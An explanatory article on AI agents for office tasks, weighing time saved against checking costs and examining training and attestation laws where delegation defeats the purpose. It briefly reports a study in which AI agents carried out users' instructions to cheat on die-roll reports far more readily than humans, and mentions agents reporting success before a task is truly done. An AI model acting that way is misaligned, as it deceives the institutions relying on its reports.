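# AI agents for routine office work, and the limits of automating compliance and training tasks

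## What AI agents are and which office tasks are mandatory

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself, reacting to what happens. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Agents can now operate much of the software in an ordinary office, including web forms, spreadsheets and customer databases. They can therefore attempt mandatory tasks such as expense claims, timesheets, access reviews, safety courses and annual declarations. Employees must do these tasks because their employer, a regulator or the law requires it. Some of the tasks exist because the organisation wants a particular person to do them, although most look suited to automation because they recur and follow a known procedure.

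The terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" have no settled definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, explains in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that "AI agent" usually means a single system, while "agentic AI" means several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives the definition used at a global bank, where agentic AI must plan and carry out a sequence of actions on its own, and those actions must change the state of other systems. This last condition matters most in an office because an error can then cause harm without anyone relying on the AI's answer, as when a wrong entry in a payroll system goes straight into the next payslip.

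### The agent loop

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do digital work, divides an agent into a model and a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness collects the instructions and the current state of the files or applications and passes them to the model. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, the loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent can make no further progress, or when it decides to stop.

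Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back the cost of a train ticket. The agent reads the date and amount on the receipt, fills in the form on the expense page and submits it. The page returns an error because the form needs a cost centre. The agent finds the code in last month's claim, enters it and tries again. The model itself chose to look there after reading the error message. This ability to choose the next step based on the last result separates agents from earlier office automation.

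Xu and colleagues distinguish an attempted action from one that the interface has accepted, one that has changed the target record, and one whose effect a person or program has checked against the requirement. A claim that a task is complete can be wrong at any of these points. Many office tasks also stay open after the agent has done its part. A form that needs a manager's approval is unfinished until the manager approves it, so an agent that reports success on submission is reporting too early.

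Browser agents matter most for mandatory tasks because so many of those tasks are now done on web pages. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and submits in them on a user's behalf. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. In one, the harness turns the page into text and numbers each button, link and field, and the model gives the number of the item to click. In the other, the model receives a picture of the page and works out where on the screen to click. Some products, such as Perplexity's Comet, have the agent built into the browser, and others, such as Claude in Chrome, add one to an existing browser.

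These agents often work in accounts where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists filling out a form on such a site as a typical use, and another OpenAI page describes an agent opening a customer database and updating an account from call notes. Vendors also offer browsers that keep the agent separate from the user's tabs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* announced one in August 2026 that can fill in forms, pull numbers from a dashboard and work through portals that have no ready-made connection. The separation is partial, since the user can sign in there too. In OpenAI's remote version, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the user logs in and the agent continues in that session. By default, the agent must ask before using a website. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT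 desktop app* advises users to check which account is active before letting the agent continue.

The website receives the agent's clicks from the employee's account, whichever browser the agent uses. Iqbal points out that the web's security checks are based on the assumption that a human is behind each action, which is false when an agent controls the browser.

### Chatbots and scripted automation

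A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Microsoft's *What is an AI agent?* gives a banking example in which a chatbot can look up an account balance, and an agent could also watch for unusual spending and transfer funds. ChatGPT now combines both. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since 15 October 2026 ChatGPT's Chrome extension has been able to read a user's open tabs in "Chat" mode and operate them in "Work" mode. OpenAI's sample requests include filling out a registration form from an event brief and stopping before submission, so that the user submits it.

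How much users can intervene varies by type of product. The AI Agent Index (2025), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, rates chat applications at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Only five of the 30 were browser agents, according to its *Further Details*, and the catalogue stops at the end of 2025.

Scripted automation is much older than AI agents. In offices it mainly takes the form of robotic process automation, or RPA, which *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) traces back to macros and to tools that recorded and replayed mouse movements. A software robot imitates a person using existing programs, copying structured data out of one application, applying fixed rules and entering the result in another. Somebody has to write every step in advance, and the robot breaks easily. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper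 on how automated systems handle errors, moving a button or renaming a form field is enough to stop it.

Scripts are still hard to beat on tasks that don't change. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script and a browser agent built to do a task that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand, downloading patients' scan reports from a laboratory's web portal. Both ran on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and had to decide for each exam on the portal whether to download the report. The script made 5 errors in 456 decisions (98.9% accuracy) and the agent made 16 (96.5%). The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Each report cost about 3 US cents with the script and 19 with the agent. The agent's results also varied more, with five reports missed in the first round and none in the second.

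The portal's layout stayed the same, so the experiment could not test adaptability, which is the main reason to pay more for an agent. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, and a stronger one might well close the gap in accuracy. The gap in speed would probably remain, since the script doesn't call a model. For one stable form that thousands of employees use, a script is likely the better tool. An agent makes more sense for a form that changes every year, or one that an employee fills in twice a year and nobody would pay a programmer to automate.

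In practice firms mix the two. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how RPA and workflow platforms now include steps that call an agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or route a message. Most of the corporate systems that Ali and colleagues observed were mixed in this way, with a fixed sequence of steps and a model carrying out some of them. They recommend giving a system the least autonomy that reliably gets the result.

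### Three groups of mandatory task

Mandatory office tasks fall roughly into filing, checking and personal duties.

In a filing task, an employee records information where the organisation needs it, for example by claiming expenses, filling in a timesheet, logging a customer complaint or entering a supplier's tax number. The information usually exists elsewhere already, such as on a receipt or in a calendar, and the work is finding it and entering it in the right field.

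Checking tasks require a judgement about somebody else's record. In an access review, a manager confirms or withdraws each person's access to a system. In a bank, software compares customers' names with sanctions lists and raises an alert at every likely match, and an analyst decides whether the customer is the person on the list. The work is repetitive and most alerts are false, but analysts review them to find the occasional true match.

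Personal duties attach to a named individual and include training courses and declarations, for example that an employee has read the code of conduct or has no financial interest in a supplier. Course topics are similar across employers. Pitt Law's *The HR Professional's Guide to Workplace Compliance Training*, which also advertises the law school's degrees, lists harassment and discrimination, workplace safety, data privacy and security, the code of conduct, and any industry-specific rules.

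The groups overlap, mostly because of attestations, statements by which a named person vouches that something is true or was done. Submitting a timesheet is a filing task, but on the last line the employee confirms that the hours are correct. An access review likewise ends with a manager putting their name to a decision.

### How a completion record arises

For the employer, an online course is mainly administrative work. The human resources department decides who needs which course and assigns it in a learning management system, software that delivers courses and tracks who has taken them. The system sends each employee a link and a deadline. The employee signs in, goes through the modules, typically slides or short videos, and takes a quiz with a pass mark. The system then creates a completion record with the date, the time spent and the score, and sends reminders to everyone who lacks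 one. If an auditor, a regulator or a court asks months or years later whether staff had the training, the department exports the records as its answer.

The content of that record depends largely on technical standards. The most familiar is SCORM, which ADL, a US Defense Department programme for online learning, created in 2000 so that a course bought from one company would run on another company's system. ADL now recommends newer standards, xAPI and cmi5, for new purchases, but its *Sharable Content Object Reference Model (SCORM)* says SCORM is still widely used. Under SCORM, the course runs in the employee's browser and exchanges a fixed set of values with the learning management system. The *SCORM Run-Time Reference Guide* lists these values, which include the learner's name and ID, whether the learner has completed and passed the course, the score, the length of the session and, for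 each question, the answer, whether it was right and how long it took. A course does not have to report all of them. Adobe's *SCORM key metrics for Learner progress and Course completion* includes the individual choices that a learner ticked.

The learner's ID comes from the learning management system, and the course can read it but not change it. The guide defines it as identifying the person "on behalf of whom" the course was launched. The list has no field for who, or what, did the clicking, so the record only shows activity in a user's account. A colleague with the password could always have produced an identical record, and now a browser agent can too. The record also doesn't show whether the user learned anything. The session length may only measure how long a window stayed open, and the score is evidence about whoever answered the questions. A completion record can help confirm that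 employees finished their training, but not that they put it into practice, although Pitt Law describes tracking as a way to confirm both.

### Three meanings of productivity

Claims that agents make office work more productive can refer to any of three quantities.

Time per task at equal quality is the narrowest measure. It compares the minutes a person spends on one task with and without the agent, to the same standard of quality. The comparison has to include the checking cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether the agent's work is right. If a claim takes fifteen minutes by hand, and with an agent it takes three minutes to give instructions and five to check the form against the receipts, the saving is seven minutes. Skipping the check would raise the saving to twelve minutes, but the quality would no longer be equal. The time the software takes is a separate matter.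 Schulz and colleagues timed two programs, not the physician, so their figures show which program is faster but not how much of the physician's day either would free.

Output per hour covers everything a worker does, so halving the time one task takes, a large effect in an experiment, can barely change weekly output if the task takes up little of the week. If a task takes up a share *s* of working time and an agent removes a fraction *r* of it, the time left for other work grows by *sr*/(1 − *s*). An employee who spends two hours of a forty-hour week on mandatory tasks and halves them with an agent has 39 hours for other work instead of 38, a rise of 2.6%. Output rises by that much only if the employee spends the extra hour working at the usual pace.

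Measuring the gain for a whole firm means comparing everything it produces with everything it pays for, including software, supervision and the cost of mistakes. This gain can be smaller than workers report. An employee who files faster may send the finance department more errors to correct, and filling in a claim quickly doesn't get the employee paid sooner if the claim still waits five days for approval. Managers may also ask for more filing once it takes less effort. The firm's gain can also be larger than workers report, for instance when timesheets arrive on time and invoices to clients go out a week earlier.

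### Output tasks and participation tasks

An output task requires only a correct result, whoever produces it. A participation task, such as learning or personally vouching for something, serves its purpose only if the named person does it.

Most filing is output work, and most personal duties are participation work. Checking is harder to classify, because a bank wants the right decision on each alert, but the bank or its regulator may also want a person to take responsibility for that decision. Saving seven minutes on an expense claim is a gain if the claim is correct, but people disagree about whether saving forty minutes on a safety course is a gain at all.

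For output tasks, the open questions are which tasks agents can complete, how often they get them right, and how much time they save once the time spent checking the result is counted. For participation tasks, the questions are what the employer or lawmakers wanted from the person, and whether the training achieves it even when employees take it themselves. In both cases, someone has to supervise the agent and answer for its mistakes, and a form that an agent submits from an employee's account carries only the employee's name.

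## When handing over a mandatory task saves time and when it defeats the purpose

Subtracting briefing and checking time from the time a task takes by hand gives the saving only if the agent gets the task right. When it fails, the employee either notices and repairs the work, or misses the fault and leaves somebody to deal with it later. A fuller estimate, in minutes, is:

saving = h − [b + v + p(d·r + (1 − d)·L)]

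Here h is the time the employee would take to do the task alone, b the time to brief the agent and v the time to check the result. The agent fails with probability p. The employee catches a share d of the failures and spends r minutes repairing each one. Each failure the employee misses leads to L minutes of extra work, for instance answering queries from the finance department or reversing a payment.

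In this invented example, a form takes 30 minutes to fill in by hand. Briefing the agent takes 3 minutes and checking its work takes 6. The agent fails three times in ten. A failure the employee catches takes the full 30 minutes to repair, and a missed one results in 200 lost minutes. If the employee catches every failure, delegating takes 18 minutes on average and saves 12. If the employee catches half, it takes 43.5 minutes on average, 13.5 more than doing the form by hand. Delegation breaks even when the employee catches just over three quarters of the failures. The table starts from the case in which the employee catches half and changes one figure at a time.

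| Change | Saving in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | −13.5 |
| Briefing takes 1.5 minutes instead of 3 | −12 |
| A repair takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | −11.25 |
| The employee catches 75% of failures | −0.75 |
| A missed failure costs 100 minutes | +1.5 |
| The agent fails 15% of the time | +3.75 |
| The employee catches every failure | +12 |

Missed failures matter most, taking up 30 minutes on average in the starting case, as long as doing the form by hand. An employer can cut that time by using a more reliable agent, checking its work better or reducing the time lost to each mistake. A quicker briefing makes almost no difference.

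By this formula, even an agent that never failed could save at most 21 minutes on this form, because the employee would still spend 9 minutes briefing and checking. On a ten-minute timesheet with the same overhead, it could save at most one minute. Much of the enthusiasm about delegation comes from longer tasks. *Management as AI superpower*, a post in One Useful Thing, a business school professor's newsletter, gives an example with tasks that took experts seven hours to do and took an hour to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and the post estimates an average saving of three hours. The formula gives about four hours before subtracting briefing time.

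Those tasks come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work. It uses a simpler version of the formula, in which the expert catches every failure and redoes the whole task. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the results for GPT-5, an earlier model. An expert took 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review the model's output, and GPT-5 made the process only 1.12 times faster. Because of the review time, even a perfect model with no waiting time could make it at most 3.7 times faster. Most mandatory forms take far less than seven hours, and checking one can easily take a third as long as filling it in.

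### How much checking is worth doing

The share of failures an employee catches depends on how long they check. Lijo assumes that in each additional minute the employee finds the same proportion of the remaining failures, so one who finds half of them in six minutes would find three quarters in twelve.

In the invented example, the best choice on that assumption is to check for about 15 minutes, which catches 83% of failures. Delegation still loses 6 minutes, so no amount of checking makes it worthwhile. If the agent fails one time in ten instead of three in ten, the best choice is to check for about 6 minutes, and delegation saves 9.5 minutes. In both cases, about 5% of forms go out with an unnoticed fault. Lijo proves the general result that a better model makes the work faster but lets through just as many errors, until it is reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. This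 result depends on how the chance of catching a fault rises with checking time, and under other assumptions the error rate does not stay constant.

Making faults easier to find improves both speed and quality. Suppose the agent shows each receipt beside the field it filled in, so that the employee finds faults twice as fast. At the original failure rate, the loss of 6 minutes becomes a gain of 3, and the share of forms with an unnoticed fault falls from 5% to 2.5%. An office may well do better with an agent whose work is easier to check than with one that is slightly more accurate.

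This all assumes that the checker knows how often the agent fails. Lijo tested what happens otherwise, using an AI model to review short financial briefs with a 30% error rate. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every brief and caught every error. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble. The experiment involved no people, but the reasoning applies to anyone who uses an agent's reputation to decide how carefully to check its work.

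### When somebody else pays for the mistake

The employee who uses the agent often doesn't bear the whole loss from a missed failure. Suppose the employee loses only 40 of the 200 minutes and the finance department loses the rest. Checking for 6 minutes and catching half the failures then saves the employee 10.5 minutes. Submitting the form without checking saves the employee 15 minutes but causes a net loss of 33 minutes for everyone combined.

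*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict. Workers choose whether to delegate and how carefully to check the result, weighing their own effort and penalty for failure, while the institution has different stakes. Delegating can therefore benefit the worker and harm the institution, even if the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Small differences between workers can also lead to large differences in behaviour, because someone slightly worse at spotting errors may stop checking altogether. In the model, changing what the worker gains or loses can help or harm the institution, so stronger incentives don't always solve the problem.

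L is also the hardest figure to estimate for compliance work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds reliability, compliance and reputational risks to an agent's direct cost before comparing it with a person's. The paper takes the size of those risks as given, so an employer would have to supply its own estimates, and a rare regulatory penalty is hard to express in minutes per form.

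### Faster steps in slow processes

A mandatory task is usually part of a longer process, so the time saved by handing it over depends on the steps before and after it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or an agent can do it and a person check the result. An agent can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain, while a person checks only the last. The expected human time for a chain is the time needed to check the last step divided by the product of the agent's success rates on every step, because the worker tries again until the whole chain succeeds.

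In one of their examples, a worker needs 25 units of time for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The agent succeeds on 95%, 30% and 90% of attempts. Judged separately, only the third step is worth giving to the agent, and the process takes 35.4. Giving the agent all three steps and checking once at the end takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6, where 4 is the time per attempt. The agent is bad at the middle step, but doing that step by hand would break the chain, and the worker would have to do the long first step too.

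The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps suit the agent moderately well and two suit it badly. If the suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, the best plan uses no AI, but if the two suitable steps come together, one check covers both and the agent does half the work. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use AI. The steps that AI carries out tend to be adjacent, and processes whose suitable steps are scattered use less AI.

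Compliance processes often split a chain of steps among several people on purpose. A purchase may need a request from one employee, approval from a second and payment by a third, so that no single person can steal the money. An agent that ran all the steps and reported once at the end would save time but remove that protection. The chaining calculation also assumes that the final check reveals any earlier failure. A finished expense form can look correct even if the agent read the wrong receipt, so the employee may catch a smaller share of failures when the chain is longer.

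Even when an agent makes one step much faster, the steps people still do may slow the whole task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers who adopted AI coding tools. Developers using all three generations of tools saved 180% more batches of code changes than they otherwise would have, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. People still had to review the code and manage the releases, and extra code did little to replace that work.

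The researchers measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. Any value below 1 means that two inputs complement each other, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that a 1% increase in code initially raises the output of the next stage by 0.5%, and that human effort there stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

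The researchers warn that software figures may not carry over to office work, but the same effect occurs in a simple queue. If a compliance officer can vet 20 new suppliers a day and receives 20 registration forms a day, an agent that cuts the time to fill in a form from 30 minutes to 9 doesn't get any supplier approved sooner. If easier filing brings in 25 forms a day, the backlog grows by five every day.

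### What goes missing when an agent takes the course

For an output task, the formula needs only a good estimate of each variable. A participation task, such as a training course or an attestation, fails if an agent does it for the person, even without mistakes. A training course is meant to change what a person knows or does, and an attestation is a person's own assurance that something is true. When an agent completes either one, the organisation has a record of training the person didn't do or an assurance the person didn't give.

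In the formula, an agent that takes a course for an employee fails with probability 1, even if it answers every question correctly, because the employee has learned nothing. Checking catches none of these failures, because a perfect score looks the same whoever earned it. The saving is therefore h − b − v − L, where L is the value of what the employee would have learned. For a 40-minute course that takes a minute to hand over, the saving is 39 minutes minus L. If the course would have taught the employee nothing, L is zero and the full 39 minutes are saved. Much of the argument about agents and training is about the size of L, which depends on whether mandatory training works when people take it themselves.

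Radical Compliance's *More on AI Agents Taking Employee Training*, a commentary for compliance officers, suggests that employers look for signs of agent use by comparing training scores with later conduct. If scores jump while control failures and misconduct reports stay the same, employees aren't learning. A useless course would produce the same pattern, though, so the comparison can't show whether employees used agents.

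Delegating an attestation may also affect honesty, because people seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state the lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report private die rolls for money, with higher numbers paying more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report the rolls, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they could set a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy.

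In experiments where people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most employees do with an agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to machines and to people. The machines were far more likely to follow instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused. The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to conflict-of-interest declarations. The experiments still support asking employees to answer the declaration themselves, since a vague request such as "get my declarations done" lets them avoid stating anything false.

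### Signals that have become cheap

Auditors and courts can't see what employees know, so they rely on signs such as completion records. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, an employer can't observe an applicant's ability, but education is easier for able people to obtain. Able people therefore get more of it, and the employer can infer ability from education even if the education teaches nothing. A signal that everyone can produce equally easily carries no information.

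AI has made tailored applications a weaker signal in the market for freelance work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring as much as a bid $26 lower, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

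Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied data from the same platform, which had offered some workers a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether an employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were which. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs and are harder to fake. By analogy, employees who take a course themselves may lose the credit for it once an auditor suspects that others used an agent.

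Completion records have always been weak evidence of what employees know, but better evidence of the employer's effort. If 1,000 employees each spend 40 minutes on a course, the employer gives up about 667 hours of paid time, which is some evidence that it takes the subject seriously. If agents complete the course instead, the employer can save most of that time and still have the same records.

Evidence that is harder to fake could replace the lost signal. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can show their ability through written work, which AI makes easier to fake, or through something like a supervised trial, which it doesn't. More supervised evidence often helps, but it can also leave employers knowing less, because the AI provider may respond by selling its help to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. That result may not apply to workplace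 training, because it comes from a market in which people pay for tools to win jobs, and employees have little reason to compete over a safety quiz. In training, the obvious equivalent of a supervised trial is a live session or a practical exercise, and its main drawback is the cost.

### Hand it over, keep it or redesign it

People who accept that agents can do these tasks still disagree about which ones they should do.

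One view is that employees should hand over any task that is mere box-ticking. If a course teaches nothing and nobody uses the record, having an agent complete it does no harm, and making a person sit through it wastes time for the sake of appearances. Employees usually can't abolish the task, so delegating it is their only remedy. An honest employee who already knows the material saves 39 minutes, and colleagues lose nothing.

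Others think employees should do personal duties themselves, even the tedious ones. The employee who decides that a course is pointless is also the one who gains from skipping it, and a person who badly needs a course on harassment may be the least likely to see the need. Even a dull course can keep someone from later claiming that nobody told them the rule. Each record that an agent creates also makes other records less believable. An employee who secretly uses an agent benefits from the trust that colleagues created by doing the task themselves.

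A more radical answer is to redesign or abolish the tasks that people want to hand over. Radical Compliance argues that employees offload training when they see no benefit in it, and that the employer should ask why. It suggests shorter sessions spread over several months and a mix of online and in-person teaching. There is also a good argument against delegating pure box-ticking. If the employer agreed that a task served only to create a record, its own software could create it without an agent clicking through the slides. The agent is useful only because someone who reads the record believes that a person did the work. But employees may also want to hand over useful tasks, and an employer can't abolish a legal duty.

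The three views nearly agree on expense reports. The employer wants a correct claim, so an agent can find the receipts and fill in the form. The employee should still confirm that the spending was genuine, since the agent can't tell from a restaurant bill who was at the table. Redesign could save more time than delegation. A company card that fills in the claim automatically, or a fixed daily allowance for meals, removes most of the form and much of the checking.

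Handing a harassment course to an agent is defensible only if the employee would have learned nothing from it, and the employee is badly placed to judge that. Any loss also falls largely on co-workers, the conflict that Huang and colleagues describe. Requiring employees to take the course themselves avoids this problem but guarantees only that they were present. If they click through without reading, the completion record is as empty as an agent's and takes longer to produce. Redesigning the course is therefore the strongest option, provided that the new version teaches something the old one didn't. A short discussion of realistic cases, with a manager in the room, would also be harder to give to an agent.

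Signing off a company's accounts takes seconds, but handing the task to an AI agent would defeat its purpose. The signature has value because a named person loses something if the accounts are wrong, and an agent has nothing comparable to lose. Abolishing the sign-off would leave nobody answerable for the accounts as a whole. A personal signature is therefore essential, but it isn't enough, because a finance director can sign a file without reading it. An agent could usefully match balances and list unusual entries while the director questions the results. The company might also shorten the file to the judgements that the director can actually vouch for.

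An employer would also need much longer to learn whether it can stop checking an agent's work on the accounts than on expense claims. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to this question, it takes about 300 checked results without a fault to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. A firm that processes 300 expense claims a month could gather that evidence in a month, while a company that signs its accounts every quarter would need 75 years.

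## What laws and regulators require a person to do

Most training laws place the duty on the employer, so an employee who lets an agent take a required course may put the employer in breach, depending on the law's wording. Some laws require the employer only to provide training, others to show that each employee completed it, and a few to check that the employee learned something. Fewer duties fall directly on individuals, such as continuing education for brokers and the certification of company accounts.

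### Duties to provide training

The EU's rule on AI literacy requires the least of individual employees. AI literacy means, roughly, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work. It originally required them to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff. Since 27 July 2026, under an amendment explained in Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), organisations must instead take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The amended article, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *AI literacy*, adds that organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

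Even before the amendment, organisations had no obligation to measure what employees knew, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

An organisation that offers a suitable course has probably met this duty even if one employee has an agent complete it. Its position would be weaker if it knew that most staff did this, because its measures must take account of what staff already know and how they use AI. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It recommends keeping records of who took part, although the law requires no certificate. Interface suggests documented competence assessments for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. The Act's separate supervision rules also apply to these systems.

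US health-privacy law goes further and requires organisations such as hospitals and health insurers to train every member of their workforce on their privacy policies, as far as each job needs it. eCFR's *Administrative requirements*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, requires this training within a reasonable time for new staff, and again for existing staff when a policy change affects their work. The rule sets no minimum length, format or test, so a hospital can give its cleaners a shorter course than its records clerks.

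A hospital must document that it "has provided" privacy training and keep the record for six years. If an agent takes the course for a clerk, the record is still accurate and seems to satisfy the duty to document, but the clerk is untrained, so the hospital probably hasn't met its duty to train. The hospital must also discipline staff who break its privacy policies, so the clerk could be punished for mishandling a patient's file after skipping the course that explained how to handle it.

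### Interactive harassment training

California and New York specify how employees must take part in harassment training. California requires employers with at least five employees to give supervisors two hours of training and other staff one hour every two years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Sexual Harassment Prevention Training* (2022). Employers must pay for the training and can't make employees do it in their own time.

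The training must be "effective interactive training", which rules out a text that employees only read. An employer can use a classroom, a live webinar or an online course that employees take individually. The online course must tell employees how to reach a trainer, who must answer questions within two business days. The California Code of Regulations also requires the trainer to keep the questions and answers for two years. If an agent takes the course, the employee hasn't had the required hour of training, even if the completion record shows a full hour.

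New York State requires every employer with at least one employee to provide yearly training, according to New York City's *Sexual Harassment Prevention Training*. The New York State Department of Labor defines interactive training as requiring "some level of participation by those being trained". Read literally, this excludes a course that an agent takes, because the person being trained doesn't participate. But the department suggests a web-based course that asks employees questions, and a browser agent can answer those.

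New York City's *Stop Sexual Harassment in NYC Act* adds a yearly training requirement for employers with 15 or more employees. The employer must be able to show that everyone completed the training and must keep records for three years. A certificate or signed acknowledgement is enough. The city's free online course puts whatever name the user types on the certificate, even if it is misspelled or left blank, and the city keeps no copy. Employers may also show the course to a group, but they must record who attended, for instance on a sign-in sheet. That sheet may be better evidence than individual certificates, since somebody in the room could see who was there. California doesn't allow employees to take its department's online course in a group.

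California has a stricter rule for janitorial workers. The California Code of Regulations' *Definitions* requires a trainer to teach them in person and allows online courses only as a supplement. The session must include questions that assess learning, exercises in applying the material and scenarios to discuss. An agent can't attend in a worker's place, and the trainer can notice when someone hasn't understood.

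### Safety training that workers must understand

In *OSHA Training Standards Policy Statement*, Michaels (2010), then head of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices that "train" and "instruct" always mean presenting information in a way that employees can understand. An employer can't meet a training duty by giving an English manual to someone who doesn't read English, or any manual to someone who can't read. Michaels told inspectors to look beyond paper records, because an employer may have a record of training that workers couldn't follow. The statement interprets existing duties and can't create new ones, but OSHA still lists it in its training guidance.

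Individual safety standards go further. The standard for switching off and locking machines before repairs requires employers to verify that employees have acquired the knowledge and skills taught. The respirator standard requires retraining when an employee's behaviour shows that they haven't retained what they learned. Training on infections carried by blood must give workers a chance to ask the trainer questions. The construction standard on falls requires a training programme that enables each employee to recognise fall hazards.

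Suppose an employer offers a clear online course on locking out machines and a technician has an agent take it. The employer may have met the general duty, because it presented the information in a form the technician could understand. But it hasn't verified the technician's knowledge, because the agent took the quiz. An inspector could quickly find the gap by asking the technician to explain the procedure. The employer could verify that knowledge by watching the technician lock out a machine.

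### Continuing education in finance

In finance, the duty to take a course can fall on the employee personally. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises US brokers under government oversight. The version of its Rule 1240 that took effect in 2023 requires every registered broker to complete FINRA's own course by the end of each year. A broker who misses the deadline becomes inactive and can't do work that requires registration, or be paid for it, until they complete the course. The broker's firm must also run its own annual training programme.

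FINRA has suspended brokers who had someone else take their courses. Those cases involved human stand-ins, but a broker who used an AI agent would have little basis for arguing that software should be allowed to take the course when a colleague isn't. The penalty also changes the incentives described earlier, because a broker who delegates the course risks their own livelihood as well as the firm's compliance.

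### Why employers keep records without a training law

According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, no federal training rule applies to all US employers. Many employers train staff anyway because they may later have to defend themselves in court. In two 1998 cases, Faragher and Ellerth, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can avoid liability for harassment by a supervisor if the harassment didn't lead to an action such as dismissal or demotion. To do so, the employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available or otherwise avoid the harm.

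For this defence, the Court required reasonable care, and training is one way to show it. SHRM overstates the test by calling training necessary. A completion record can help because it suggests that the employer tried to prevent harassment and that the employee knew how to complain.

Agents could make training records misleading as evidence. An employee whose agent took the course may never have learned where to report harassment. In court, the employer could use the completion record to argue that the employee knew, and the employee could rebut this only by admitting that they had used an agent. If the harasser was a supervisor whose agent took the course, the record would still be evidence that the employer had tried to prevent harassment. It would count for much less if managers knew that supervisors routinely used agents to complete the training and did nothing to stop them.

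Prosecutors also consider training when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) lists questions for them to consider, including whether the company tested employees on what they had learned, how it dealt with those who failed, and whether the training affected their behaviour. The guidance doesn't require companies to hold courses, but a company that can show only a 100% completion rate has little evidence on these points. Quiz scores would be better evidence, but if AI agents took the quizzes, the company might mislead prosecutors without knowing it. Comparing scores with employees' later conduct, which Radical Compliance recommends for spotting agents, would also help show whether the training affected behaviour.

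### Certifying company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer answerable for its financial reports. Section 302 requires each of them to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also accept responsibility for the controls, the procedures that keep the company's reporting accurate, and state that they have evaluated them. They must confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by the people who run them.

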